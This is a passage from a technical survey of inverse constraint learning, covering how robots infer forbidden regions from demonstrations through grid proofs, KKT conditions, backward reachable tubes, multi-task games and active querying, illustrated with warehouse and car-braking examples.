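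If a person's recorded positions are half a metre apart, the learner can at best prove that the outer half metre of a closed area is forbidden. In a closed block four metres square, it cannot prove that the inner three-by-three metres, or 56% of the floor, are forbidden. More frequent recording increases the share that cannot be proved forbidden. That share is 90% when positions are 10 cm apart, and as recording becomes continuous, the learner can prove at most that the boundary is forbidden.

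Dividing the floor into cells larger than a step gets around the limit, because the learner can then mark a whole cell as forbidden at once, though with some loss of precision. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, prove that the learner never marks a permitted cell as forbidden if no cell contains both permitted and forbidden ground, and if each better route has a recorded point in every cell it crosses. If only the first condition fails, the area marked as forbidden can extend past the true boundary, but by no more than the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a cell.

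If the second condition fails, the learner can mark the wrong cell as forbidden. A fast trajectory may jump across the forbidden region between two recorded points, leaving a permitted cell elsewhere on the route as the only recorded cell that no demonstration visited. Chou and colleagues saw similar errors with the simulated car, where the learner marked some permitted but unvisited cells as forbidden. When a later demonstration passes through such a cell, their method drops the trajectory that led to the mistake.

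The theorem gives only an upper limit on what the learner can prove, and the learner often falls well short of it. One reason is that the system's dynamics can restrict the alternative routes. If only one sequence of controls gets a vehicle from the start to the goal in the time allowed, there are no counterfactual trajectories and the learner can prove nothing.

The cost function also matters, and path length is particularly uninformative beside a long straight edge. To prove that a point just inside the edge is forbidden, the learner needs a path that is shorter than the demonstration and enters the region only at that point. The points before and after it on the path are both outside the region, on the same side of the edge. The shortest route between them is a straight line that stays on permitted ground, so entering the region can only lengthen the path. In the test with the U-shaped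 obstacle, the learner did not prove that the cells along the long straight edges were forbidden.

Corners and thin barriers are easier to prove forbidden. Cutting a corner saves distance. If a path can cross a barrier with just one point inside it, the demonstrated way around may be much longer than the crossing.

A learner can fill in the rest of a region by making further assumptions. When Chou and colleagues added a preference for maps in which neighboring cells have the same label, the learner in the same test recovered the whole U without error. But that preference is a guess about what forbidden regions look like, so the result is no longer a proof.

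The cells can be ranges of a property such as steepness instead of patches of floor. In another test, a robot slipped wherever a hillside was too steep, and the learner divided steepness into about thirty bands. From one demonstration, it correctly found that slopes of 0.05 or more were forbidden. A limit learned this way also applies to hillsides that nobody has crossed.

### Demonstrators who are not quite optimal

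People rarely find the best route, and a better route that someone overlooked doesn't prove that anything is forbidden. The learner can still draw conclusions from unused routes if it knows how far from optimal a demonstrator can be. Suppose a demonstration's cost *c* is at most 1 + δ times the lowest permitted cost. Then the learner can conclude that a counterfactual trajectory breaks a rule only if it costs less than *c*/(1 + δ). If δ = 0.25 and the demonstrated crossing takes 50 seconds, this applies only to routes that take less than 40 seconds. The larger δ is, the fewer trajectories the learner can use.

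Chou and colleagues tested a compromise on people steering a car in a driving simulator, around a box and between some trees. For a demonstration of cost *c*, the learner treated any trajectory costing less than 0.9*c* as certainly unsafe. For a cost *c*′ between 0.9*c* and *c*, it set the probability that the trajectory was unsafe to

1 − (*c*′ − 0.9*c*) / (0.1*c*)

For example, if someone took 20 seconds, an alternative of 17 seconds was certainly unsafe, one of 19 seconds was unsafe with probability 0.5, and one of 19.8 seconds with probability 0.1. The learner then estimated a probability for each cell instead of a definite label. Its error was higher than in any of the other experiments.

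The rule assumes that drivers are never more than about 11% slower than the best permitted route. If the best permitted route takes 20 seconds and a driver takes 23, the threshold is 20.7 seconds. The 20-second route is below that threshold, so the learner wrongly treats it as certainly forbidden.

Sometimes the data reveal such a mistake. If a trajectory better than the demonstrated one passes only through cells that demonstrators visited, it cannot contain a forbidden cell, so the solver finds no solution. Chou and colleagues suggest choosing the constraint that leaves as few better trajectories as possible unexplained. This gives the learner an answer, but the contradiction still shows that at least one demonstrator was less careful than the learner assumed.

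A weaker assumption is that demonstrators make good small choices but may overlook a very different route. Someone might walk around the left side of a rack in 60 seconds when the right side would take 50. If the learner assumes the whole route is optimal, it will conclude that something blocks the right side. If it assumes only that the route is locally optimal, meaning no small permitted change would improve it, it can infer something about the edge of the rack but nothing about the right side.

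The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea mathematically. At a locally optimal trajectory, any small change that would lower the cost must violate a constraint that the trajectory already touches. If the path curves although the known costs favor a straight line, an unknown constraint must be keeping it from straightening. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, search for constraints that would make every demonstration satisfy these conditions. Their method no longer has to sample lower-cost trajectories, and it also works when the learner is unsure of the cost function.

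*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, by Papadimitriou and Li (2023), shows that inferring constraints depends heavily on knowing where a path touches a boundary. If the learner knows which points of a demonstration lie on which boundary, it can calculate simple linear constraints exactly. For example, in a plane, two distinct points on a straight boundary determine the whole line. The learner usually doesn't know this, so the method alternates between estimating how strongly a constraint affects the path at each moment and adjusting the constraint to fit. It adds constraints one at a time until another no longer helps enough. In simulations, the inferred constraints forbade less than those of an earlier method and were about as safe. However, the alternation is only guaranteed to reach a solution that neither step can improve, which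 may not be the true constraint.

Careful demonstrators create a different problem because they keep some distance from a boundary in case something goes wrong. A learner that mistook the edge of their paths for the edge of the forbidden region would infer too large a region. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) models demonstrators who cannot predict or observe their own motion exactly and who steer to obey the constraints even in the worst case. The learner looks for constraints under which this cautious behavior is locally optimal.

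All of these methods still need demonstrations that are close to locally optimal. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four simulated robots, giving the learner one demonstration from each robot and the whole constraint except for one number. The learner's estimate was close to the true value for three of the robots. The fourth, a four-legged robot, was allowed to back up as far as position −3, but the learner estimated the limit as −2.05, which forbids 0.95 units of permitted ground. That robot's demonstration fitted the KKT conditions for local optimality less well than the others did.

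### Better routes from a learned simulator

So far the learner has also needed equations for how the system moves. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method by Zhang and colleagues, instead trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action, then uses the network as a simulator. The method takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the actions to make 64 variants, and simulates each one. It also simulates the demonstrator's own actions from the same starting state and keeps the variants that score higher than those actions.

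The score is the reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward after them. Without that estimate, a variant could win by doing well during those steps but ending in a state that leads to little later reward.

The justification is a lemma that applies the original argument to part of a run. For a stretch of *H* steps, let

*J* = (reward over the *H* steps) + γ^*H* × *V*\*(final state)

where the discount γ also applies within the *H* steps, and *V*\* is the most that anyone could still earn from the final state without breaking a rule. If a variant has a higher *J* than the demonstration, it must break a rule during the *H* steps. To see why, assume that it does not. The demonstrator could then have followed the variant for *H* steps and continued in the best permitted way, and this would have been a permitted run with a higher total reward. That is impossible if the demonstration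 was optimal. If no permitted way to continue exists, *V*\* is minus infinity and the variant cannot score higher in the first place.

The lemma assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal and that the learner has an exact simulator and the exact value of *V*\*. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold in practice. Requiring *V*\* is especially awkward because it depends on the constraints the learner is trying to find. The method replaces it with a network trained on the rewards that demonstrators went on to earn. This network has to extrapolate to states that demonstrators never reached, and if its estimate there is too high, the learner will treat a permitted variant as forbidden.

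To find out how often this happens, the researchers checked the selected variants against the true constraints on five simulated robots. On three robots, every selected variant violated the constraints at least once. On the other two, 92% and 95% did. This is good support for the selection rule, but two of the tasks were easy. They rewarded the robot for moving forward and limited its speed, so almost any way of earning more reward involved speeding. The researchers also compared the selected variants with a separate set of recordings rather than with the variants the method rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed.

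The lemma shows only that a variant breaks a rule somewhere in its 24 steps. The 2018 algorithm looks for the step responsible by changing one waypoint at a time. CF-KKT instead trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to give the states in a selected variant a high average score, so permitted states can be scored as forbidden too. Between 75% and 100% of the states in the selected variants were in fact forbidden, depending on the robot.

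Counterfactual trajectories are not enough on their own, because they contain no evidence that anything is permitted. A constraint network trained only on them was good at ranking forbidden states above permitted ones, but it rejected every transition in a large set of test recordings. A network trained only on the KKT conditions at the demonstrations allowed too much on four of the five robots. CF-KKT combines the two, and the share of transitions it allowed differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the counterfactual trajectories alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

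### How well it works in mazes and on robots

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an ICRL method that Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) introduced in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. ICSDICE also infers constraints from behavior that would earn more reward than the experts did. It estimates that behavior from recorded runs, which in these tests included some by worse performers that could break the rules. CF-KKT learned its constraints from the expert demonstrations alone.

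Zhang and colleagues first used four simulated mazes with obstacles of different shapes. They scored each method's map of the forbidden region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. A perfect map scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. The difference was largest for a round obstacle, where CF-KKT scored 0.815 and ICSDICE 0.428.

These scores compare where each method places the forbidden region, not how much it forbids. The methods rate danger on different scales, so a point counted as unsafe if its rating was above the 85th percentile for that method's map. About 15% of the maze is therefore marked unsafe on every map, and the scores don't penalize a method that would have forbidden half the maze with its own threshold.

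The researchers then had a planner find routes through the mazes using each method's map. Depending on the maze, the simulated agent spent 14% to 21% of its time in forbidden areas with ICSDICE's map and 4% to 9% with CF-KKT's. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze, because the controller that followed the planned route sometimes clipped corners.

On the five robots, CF-KKT reduced rule-breaking steps by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which it broke on 2.8 steps out of 1,000 instead of 87.5. ICSDICE's results on that task varied widely between training runs, so its average partly reflects a few very bad runs. The smallest reduction was for a two-legged running robot with a limit on how far back it could go. It still spent 54 steps out of 1,000 beyond the limit, down from 83. Compared with ICSDICE,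 the robots earned more reward with CF-KKT on two of the five tasks and less on the other three.

CF-KKT no longer needs the equations of motion, but it still depends on the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. For a four-legged robot with a limit on how fast its joints could turn, violations rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. Training the network to also match how the reward changes with each state and action reduced that only to 67.

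## How can a forbidden region be told apart from an irrelevant or unreachable one?

More recordings of the same crossing can rule out chance as the reason a region is empty. They do little to rule out the other explanations, under which the region would stay empty however many recordings are made. To distinguish those from a prohibition, someone has to change the task, the starting point or the demonstrator and see whether anyone then enters the region.

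### Regions off every good route

Suppose workers only carry parcels from the loading dock to the packing station, and aisle 4 is far out of their way. The nominal visit probability *p* is 0, so twenty crossings leave the likelihood ratio at 1. An errand for which aisle 4 would be an obvious route would provide evidence about whether it is forbidden. If *p* is 0.8 on the new errand, two runs without a visit give a ratio of 1/0.2², or 25. A third raises the ratio to 125, which increases the probability that the aisle is forbidden from a prior of 1 in 100 to 56%. A single visit would rule out a hard closure.

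*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) makes the same distinction for single actions. An action's advantage is the change in total reward if the expert took it once in a given state and then carried on as usual. Suppose a worker never turns into aisle 4, though doing so would save 10 seconds. The turn has an advantage of 10, and the method classes it as constraint-violating, by the same reasoning as for an unused better route. If turning into aisle 2, also never done, would add 15 seconds, its advantage is −15, and the method classes it as non-critical and does not forbid it.

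This approach looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior, so it leaves out real prohibitions that never reduced the expert's reward. For this reason, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones in two of the four small grids the researchers tested.

Yue, Li and Liu suggest that a route with the same reward as the expert's must be forbidden if the expert never takes it. This follows only if the expert would otherwise have used both routes. A worker who always takes the left of two equally fast aisles out of habit provides no evidence about whether the right-hand aisle is forbidden. Their formal definition is safer than this informal argument because it counts an unused action with no advantage as non-critical.

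### Regions out of reach

A learner can use its nominal model to check whether a demonstrator could have reached a region. If no sequence of actions leads there from the recorded starting points in the time available, *p* is 0. Even when some routes exist, there may be too few to learn much from. In one test in their 2019 study, Chou and colleagues found that a neural network did worse than it had with robot arms, because the more restrictive dynamics left fewer unsafe trajectories to sample. They had to assume the forbidden region's shape to infer more about it.

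A region may also be unreachable because something else blocks the way. Suppose a storeroom opens only onto aisle 4. Once the learner infers that the aisle is closed, *p* for the storeroom falls to 0, and the lack of visits to the storeroom is no longer evidence of a second rule. The same effect hid part of the obstacle in the test with 16 volunteers.

To find out whether the storeroom has a rule of its own, the learner needs a run that starts inside it or enters by another door. If a worker who starts there moves around freely, only the aisle is off limits. A map or a camera can show whether a physical barrier keeps people out of the aisle. The recorded paths can't, since people walk around a wall and a painted line in the same way.

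### Limits of the demonstrator's body or skill

Comparing demonstrators with different abilities helps distinguish a rule from a limit on what one demonstrator can do. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. If the learner also watches several sports cars that accelerate harder but never exceed 100 km/h, then the acceleration limit came from the first car's engine, and the speed limit is probably a rule.

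This comparison needs a separate nominal model for each demonstrator. A van that cannot reach 100 km/h has *p* = 0 for speeding, so its recordings provide no evidence for or against a speed limit. If a sports car would speed on 60% of runs when allowed to, five runs without speeding give a likelihood ratio of about 98 in favor of a limit.

Skill and habit are harder to model than engine power. A new forklift driver may avoid a narrow aisle because the turn is difficult, and only a better driver can show whether the aisle is open. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) assumes that the expert follows a known controller, which heads for the goal and ignores safety, and departs from it only to stay safe. If the expert departs for any other reason, such as limited skill or habit, the learned constraint becomes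 too large because it includes the states that the controller would have visited. For example, if a worker always detours past the coffee machine, the method would treat the floor on the direct route as forbidden.

Random errors seem to do less harm than habits. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a simulated expert's actions, their method no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but it still learned behavior that earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. One likely reason is that random errors scatter a demonstrator's visits, whereas a habit leaves the same area empty every time.

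### Runs missing from the recordings

A region can also look empty because someone removed the runs that entered it. In an appendix on actions with uncertain outcomes, Scobee and Sastry assume that people provide only successful runs as demonstrations. If an action leads with some probability to a dead end, where every next move would break a rule, that proportion of its uses will be missing from the demonstrations.

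Let *f*(*a*) be the chance that action *a* leads to such a dead end, and π(*a*) the share of the time people choose it. Its share in the remaining recordings is

π(*a*)(1 − *f*(*a*)) / Σ π(*a*′)(1 − *f*(*a*′))

where the sum covers all the permitted actions. Suppose workers choose equally often between some stairs and a slippery ramp, and 30% of the trips down the ramp end in a fall. Out of a hundred runs, the recordings keep all 50 on the stairs and 35 on the ramp, so the ramp's share appears to be 41%. If 90% of the trips end in a fall, its share appears to be 9%. If they all do, the ramp is missing from the recordings even though half the workers tried it.

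The selection also removes every run in which someone falls, so a learner that estimates outcomes from the remaining runs will conclude that the ramp never makes anyone slip. Scobee and Sastry adjust the outcome probabilities in the same way as the choices, but they stress that the adjusted probabilities describe only the demonstrations. A robot should not use them to plan a trip down the ramp.

Runs can also be missing for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose the camera in aisle 4 is broken and the office deletes every run with a gap in it. If half of all workers use the aisle, twenty surviving runs without a visit seem to give a ratio of about a million in favor of a closure. The correct ratio is 1, because no surviving run could have shown a visit. The ratio depends on the chance that a run would both enter the region and stay in the dataset. The learner therefore needs to know how many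 runs were made, how many were removed and why. Any runs removed because of accidents are worth requesting, since they show directly where things go wrong.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even a complete set of runs by skilled demonstrators leaves unvisited some places that no rule mentions, such as a one-way corridor that leads only into an aisle the supervisor has closed. The runs include no visits to the aisle or the corridor, so they don't show which one the supervisor closed. When each action has only one possible outcome, Scobee and Sastry forbid any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeat this step until nothing changes.

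*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to systems that move continuously. The failure set is the set of states that the rule itself forbids. Its backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which failure is unavoidable.

For a car driving straight at a wall with no room to steer, the failure set is contact with the wall. At speed *v* and with maximum deceleration *b*, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so if it is any closer than that, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

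| Speed | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m |

With the better brakes, a careful driver is never 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, even though a car in that state has not yet hit anything. A learner that records both position and speed will forbid that combination. It will not forbid the distance itself, because slower cars are often 20 m from the wall. With the weaker brakes, the same wall produces a larger forbidden region.

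Demonstrations cannot separate the failure set from the tube, however many safe runs the learner sees. A driver who never hits the wall never enters the tube, because a collision would follow, and a driver who never enters the tube never hits the wall, because the wall is part of the tube. The rules "avoid the wall" and "avoid the tube" therefore permit exactly the same driving, so the best permitted driving is the same under both.

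If there are disturbances such as wind, the tube also includes states from which only the worst possible gust would cause a failure. A driver could pass safely through such a state in calm weather, so the argument applies only to demonstrators who guard against the worst case.

Qadri and colleagues also describe conditions under which a learner recovers exactly the tube. It starts by training a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without any constraint. A bonus for random behavior ensures that this policy visits every state with some probability. A classifier then gives each state the score

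log(learner's visit frequency / expert's visit frequency)

The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else. If the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube, the states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube.

That condition is hard for an expert to meet. If a courtyard is surrounded by closed floor, someone inside could stay there safely, so the courtyard is not part of the tube. But an expert who starts outside never gets in, while the unconstrained learner does, so the classifier forbids the courtyard too. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks cover more of the space than demonstrations of one, but the extra tasks would help here only if at least one started in the courtyard.

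### Tests with two simulated cars

The researchers tested their result on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The driver could add or subtract up to 1.5 units of speed in the more agile car, but only 0.7 in the other. Both cars rolled forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the more agile car could reverse at 0.9, faster than even a diagonal push, while the less agile car could reverse at only 0.1. The less agile car also turned more slowly, so a push could force it into the obstacle from many more positions and headings.

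The researchers trained an expert for each of about 200 start and goal pairs, and ran Kim and colleagues' method on the demonstrations. They also calculated the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. The learned region resembled the tube for both cars and was larger for the less agile one, although the obstacle was the same. For the agile car, the tube was almost identical to the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this explains why the difference between the tube and the obstacle had gone unnoticed, since earlier studies often used agile systems.

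The learned regions still contained errors, which the researchers attribute to sparse coverage of parts of the space. The test used only one kind of vehicle and one obstacle, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how close the match would be for a more complicated robot.

The tube is more useful than the failure set for some purposes, such as training safety filters. A safety filter changes a controller's commands only when they would lead to failure. It has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so its design depends on where the tube begins. Yang and Sibai use the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a filter on the labels. Across four simulated systems, including a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum, their filters outperformed two earlier methods that learn from demonstrations and did about as well as filters trained with the true labels.

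### Using the constraint on another robot

A constraint that includes the tube can cause problems when a different robot uses it. Suppose the learner infers the constraint from cars that brake at 4 m/s² and applies it to a car that brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the new car has to stay 50 m from the wall, although 25 m would be enough. Under this constraint, it could not do a job that requires driving at 20 m/s until 40 m from the wall. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious.

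In the opposite direction, the weaker car receives a constraint that forbids 20 m/s only within 25 m of the wall, 10 m/s only within 6.3 m, and so on. This is enough if the car plans ahead, because to avoid every forbidden combination later it has to start braking at 50 m, which is exactly its own limit. But a controller that checks only the present state would wrongly allow 20 m/s at 30 m from the wall, where the weaker car can no longer stop in time.

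Qadri and colleagues agree that the first robot's constraint transfers without loss if that robot is so agile that its tube is just the failure set, but they argue that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a less agile one too cautious. This does not follow if the less agile robot's tube contains the other's, as they assume. A robot that starts outside its own tube can avoid failure indefinitely without entering that tube, so it never has to enter the smaller tube inside it. For example, the car that brakes at 8 m/s² is only moderately agile, and its constraint did not make the weaker car too cautious.

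Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. For the two cars, this gives the smaller tube, so the weaker car adds nothing. Combining constraints would help more if one car braked well and another steered well, because each could escape from some states that the other could not. However, if any one of the learned constraints wrongly omits a forbidden state, the combined constraint omits it too.

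They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on how the robot moves. In the car example, a learner that recorded only position would forbid just the wall. The constraint would then transfer to any car, but each car would have to compute its own stopping distance.

The inferred constraint can also be too small for a new task. In their 2025 study of transfer, Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint learned in one setting prevents violations in another, but only for state-action pairs that offer more reward than the expert's behavior in both settings. Suppose aisles 4 and 5 are both closed, but only aisle 4 would have been a shortcut in the original task. The learner infers only that aisle 4 is closed. If aisle 5 becomes a shortcut in the new task, the guarantee does not cover it.

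Yue and colleagues point out that a learner could guarantee safety by forbidding everything the expert did not do, at the cost of good performance. They therefore also look at how much an inferred constraint interferes with the best permitted behavior in the new setting. They score that behavior as if the inferred constraint were correct, and measure how far it falls short of the highest possible score. A large shortfall means that the inferred constraint penalizes actions that are actually allowed. The shortfall is at most

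(2/η) × max(*d*² sin²(θ)/2, 2ε₁/σ)

Here θ is an angle that measures how much the two sets of transition probabilities differ, *d* is the error in the learned cost, and ε₁ bounds the shortfall when only the reward changes. The constants η and σ depend on the problem. If the transitions stay the same, θ is 0 and the first term disappears. That term is about eight times as large at 30° as at 10°. The result assumes that the true constraint is the same in both settings and that behavior covers every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency, and it offers little assurance to a learner that has observed only one task.

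### A game between behavior and constraints

Varied tasks help because some make a forbidden region attractive, so the lack of demonstrations there becomes evidence that it is forbidden. Other tasks lead people through permitted regions that previously had no demonstrations. Chou and colleagues' 2018 algorithm could already combine unsafe trajectories from several tasks, as long as the tasks shared the same forbidden region. Kim and colleagues developed a more general method, which they describe as a game between two players and which works with neural networks and ordinary reinforcement learning.

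The policy player looks for behavior that earns as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a constraint that penalizes this behavior as much as possible compared with the expert's. Let *J*(π, *f*) be the average total of *f* that a policy π collects in one run, π_E the expert's policy, *r* the reward, *c* the cost that represents the constraint, and λ the price of each unit of cost. The value of the game is

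*J*(π_E, *r* − λ*c*) − *J*(π, *r* − λ*c*)

The constraint player chooses *c* to maximize this, and the policy player chooses π to minimize it. The multiplier λ rises whenever the policy's cost exceeds the limit.

In the warehouse, the policy player might start by cutting through aisle 4. The experts never do, so the constraint player penalizes that aisle. The policy player then finds the next best route. If the experts use that route too, the constraint player gains nothing by penalizing it. Each new constraint has to separate the experts from all the policies tried so far, which keeps the players from cycling through the same moves.

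Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, one of the constraints learned over successive rounds leads to behavior with at least as much reward as the expert's. That behavior's cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks with more rounds. The learned constraint may still differ from the true one. The result holds even if the expert isn't optimal, so it requires less of the expert than Chou and colleagues' proofs do.

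With one task, the game can produce constraints that are far too strict. Reinforcement learning methods commonly reward some randomness, so the policy player has a small chance of visiting every state it can reach. Suppose it steps on a certain floor tile on 1% of runs and the expert never does. Putting a cost of 1 on that tile raises the policy player's average cost by 0.01 and leaves the expert's unchanged. The constraint player gains from this, and from doing the same to every other tile the expert missed, so unless its choice of constraints is limited, it ends up forbidding everything the expert did not do. The same mechanism produced exactly the tube in Qadri and colleagues' theorem, where the experts covered all the safe states.

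The multi-task version has one policy player per task, each with its own reward, and a single constraint player. The constraint player may only choose constraints that every expert satisfies. If an expert on any task walks across a tile, the constraint player cannot choose a constraint that forbids that tile.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint completely, up to its scale. They represent each expert as a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, where each coordinate is how often the expert uses that pair. The experts who use up exactly their allowed cost lie on a flat surface in that space. In two dimensions the surface is a line, which two points determine, and in general the learner needs as many suitable experts as there are dimensions. Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid with eight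 moves would require 648 experts.

The experts must also be optimal and different enough that no expert's visit frequencies are a mixture of the others'. The constraint must reduce the reward each of them can get, because an expert who would behave the same way without it provides no evidence of it.

This result also requires each expert to use every available state-action pair at least occasionally, which makes it less relevant to empty regions. An expert who obeys a hard prohibition never uses the forbidden pairs, and so fails this condition. The result therefore suits limits on total cost, where low costs in some places can offset high costs in others.

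Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal. A robot only needs the constraint to be right in places where it will have a reason to go. Their second guarantee assumes that the training tasks and future tasks are random draws from the same distribution. The number of tasks the learner needs then grows in proportion to

log(*M*/δ) × (2*T*)² / ε²

where *M* is the number of possible constraints, *T* is the number of steps in a run, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Raising the number of possible constraints from a thousand to a million takes only about 1.7 times as many if δ is 5%.

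With enough tasks, the learner is nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks and earns nearly as much reward, but only on average. If one errand in a thousand leads through aisle 4, the learner can be completely wrong about the aisle without changing the average much. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the robot later moves to a job with a different mix of errands.

### One task and ten tasks in a maze

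Kim and colleagues compared one task with ten in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty of 1. The learner did not know where the walls were. Each of the ten tasks started in one of the two left corners and ended in a cell in the rightmost column.

With demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have kept the robot from completing more than half of the ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it approximately recovered the real walls. After one round of the game, its behavior matched the experts' reward and violations across the tasks, though it took longer to learn the map of the maze.

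The researchers also tried training a separate constraint for each task and combining the ten results, either by averaging them or by taking the highest value in each cell, but neither method worked. Suppose only one expert uses a certain corridor. The other nine constraints may all mark it as a wall, so the average is close to 0.9 and the highest value is 1. When the learner pools the demonstrations before training, that one expert's demonstrations are enough to show that the corridor is open.

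This is good evidence that variety matters more than a better way of combining narrow results. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the researchers tested the robot on the same ten tasks they had used for training. All the tasks also crossed the maze from left to right, so a robot moving in another direction might still treat permitted space as forbidden.

### Choosing what to watch next

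If the learner can request demonstrations, it can look for the most informative tasks. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It draws several possible constraints that fit the data so far, then finds the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain.

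The method then searches for a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them would have to touch the boundary there. It makes one request in case the forbidden region bulges outward at that point and another in case it curves inward. In effect, it selects errands with a high *p*, where the direct route would cross the suspected region if nothing were in the way.

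In simulations, the researchers compared these requests with randomly chosen ones. For a wheeled robot and three obstacles of different shapes, the share of points the learner classified wrongly fell from 0.9–5.1% to less than 0.5%. For a quadcopter, it fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement for the wheeled robot was near the edges of the obstacles. The method also made fewer errors on a real seven-joint robot arm, though the researchers give no overall figure.

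The simulated demonstrators always produced locally optimal paths, which human demonstrators might not. Requesting a demonstration can also be dangerous, because the learner has to choose the starting point before it knows the constraint. For some requests, the method required only a 30% probability that the start was safe. A person would need to be free to refuse, and a refusal would be useful evidence.

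The learner can also explore by itself. In their 2024 paper on exploration, Yue and colleagues let the learner observe, in each state it visits, where its action leads and what the expert would do there. This gives information about states the expert would not reach unaided. Their first algorithm sends the learner to the states where its constraint estimate could be most wrong. The upper bound on that error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes about four times as many visits.

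Their second algorithm explores only with policies that might be optimal. It ignores places where the reward is too low to make them worth visiting, since a mistake about whether they are forbidden would not change the robot's behavior. In four small grids, it needed fewer samples than the first algorithm and four standard exploration methods, and reached similar performance. What it learns depends on the current task, though, and a different reward could make the ignored places worth visiting.

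The exploring learner also has to visit the places it is learning about. Zhang and colleagues object to this because the learner may break the constraint it is meant to find. The second algorithm limits the cost of its exploration, but it calculates that cost from its current estimate of the constraint, which is least reliable at the start. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but in a real warehouse the first trip into aisle 4 could bring down the damaged rack.

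## How does the kind of rule a learner can express decide what it forbids?

When people walk around a spot, a learner can infer that something about it is forbidden. How far the inferred prohibition extends beyond that spot depends on which rules the learner can express.

A yard beside the warehouse is five cells wide and five cells deep. Workers push carts from the middle of the west side to the middle of the east side. They move one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, and want to take as few steps as possible. Three cells, A, B and C, are rough ground, and the true rule is that carts must stay off rough ground. A is in the center of the yard, on the direct route. B is in the northwest corner, far from any useful route. C is in the southeast corner, behind a wall.

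The direct route takes four steps, but in all twenty recorded crossings the workers take six, passing north or south of A. Together, the crossings cover every cell in the three middle rows except A, and none enters the top or bottom row. Suppose that under the nominal model, 60% of crossings pass through A. With A closed, 1% pass through B, at most 1% through any other unvisited cell, and none through C.

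### One yard and several kinds of rule

A learner that forbids single cells one at a time, using Scobee and Sastry's method, forbids A and then stops, because no other unvisited cell has a high enough visit probability. A robot with an errand in the northwest corner would drive straight across B.

If the learner can forbid any set of cells, the best fit forbids A, B and eight smooth cells, which are all the unvisited cells that a crossing could have reached. Adding C makes no difference to the fit. A more careful learner forbids a cell only when an unused better route proves that the cell must be forbidden. Cell A is the only unvisited cell on the four-step route, so it must be forbidden. That cuts the number of possible forbidden sets from 2,048 to 1,024, but B, C and the eight smooth cells remain undetermined.

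Rules about actions can't explain the detour if the only actions are the four moves, because a worker would enter A by stepping east, and workers step east all over the yard. Suppose instead that a cart needs its low gear on rough ground. The workers never use low gear, so the learner can forbid it everywhere, which keeps carts out of A, B and C. But this ban also stops a robot from using low gear to carry glass on smooth ground, which the true rule allows.

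A learner that can use roughness as a feature forbids all three rough cells and nothing else. If it assumes instead that the forbidden region is a single rectangle, it has to put the rectangle on A and can't make it any larger, because workers have visited all four neighboring cells. It then treats every other cell as guaranteed safe, which is wrong for B and C.

| Rules the learner can express | A | B | C | Smooth unvisited cells |
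|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells, added one at a time | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Any set of cells, best fit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Either | Forbidden |
| Any set of cells, proofs only | Forbidden | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Actions, including low gear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted, but not in low gear |
| Features, including roughness | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
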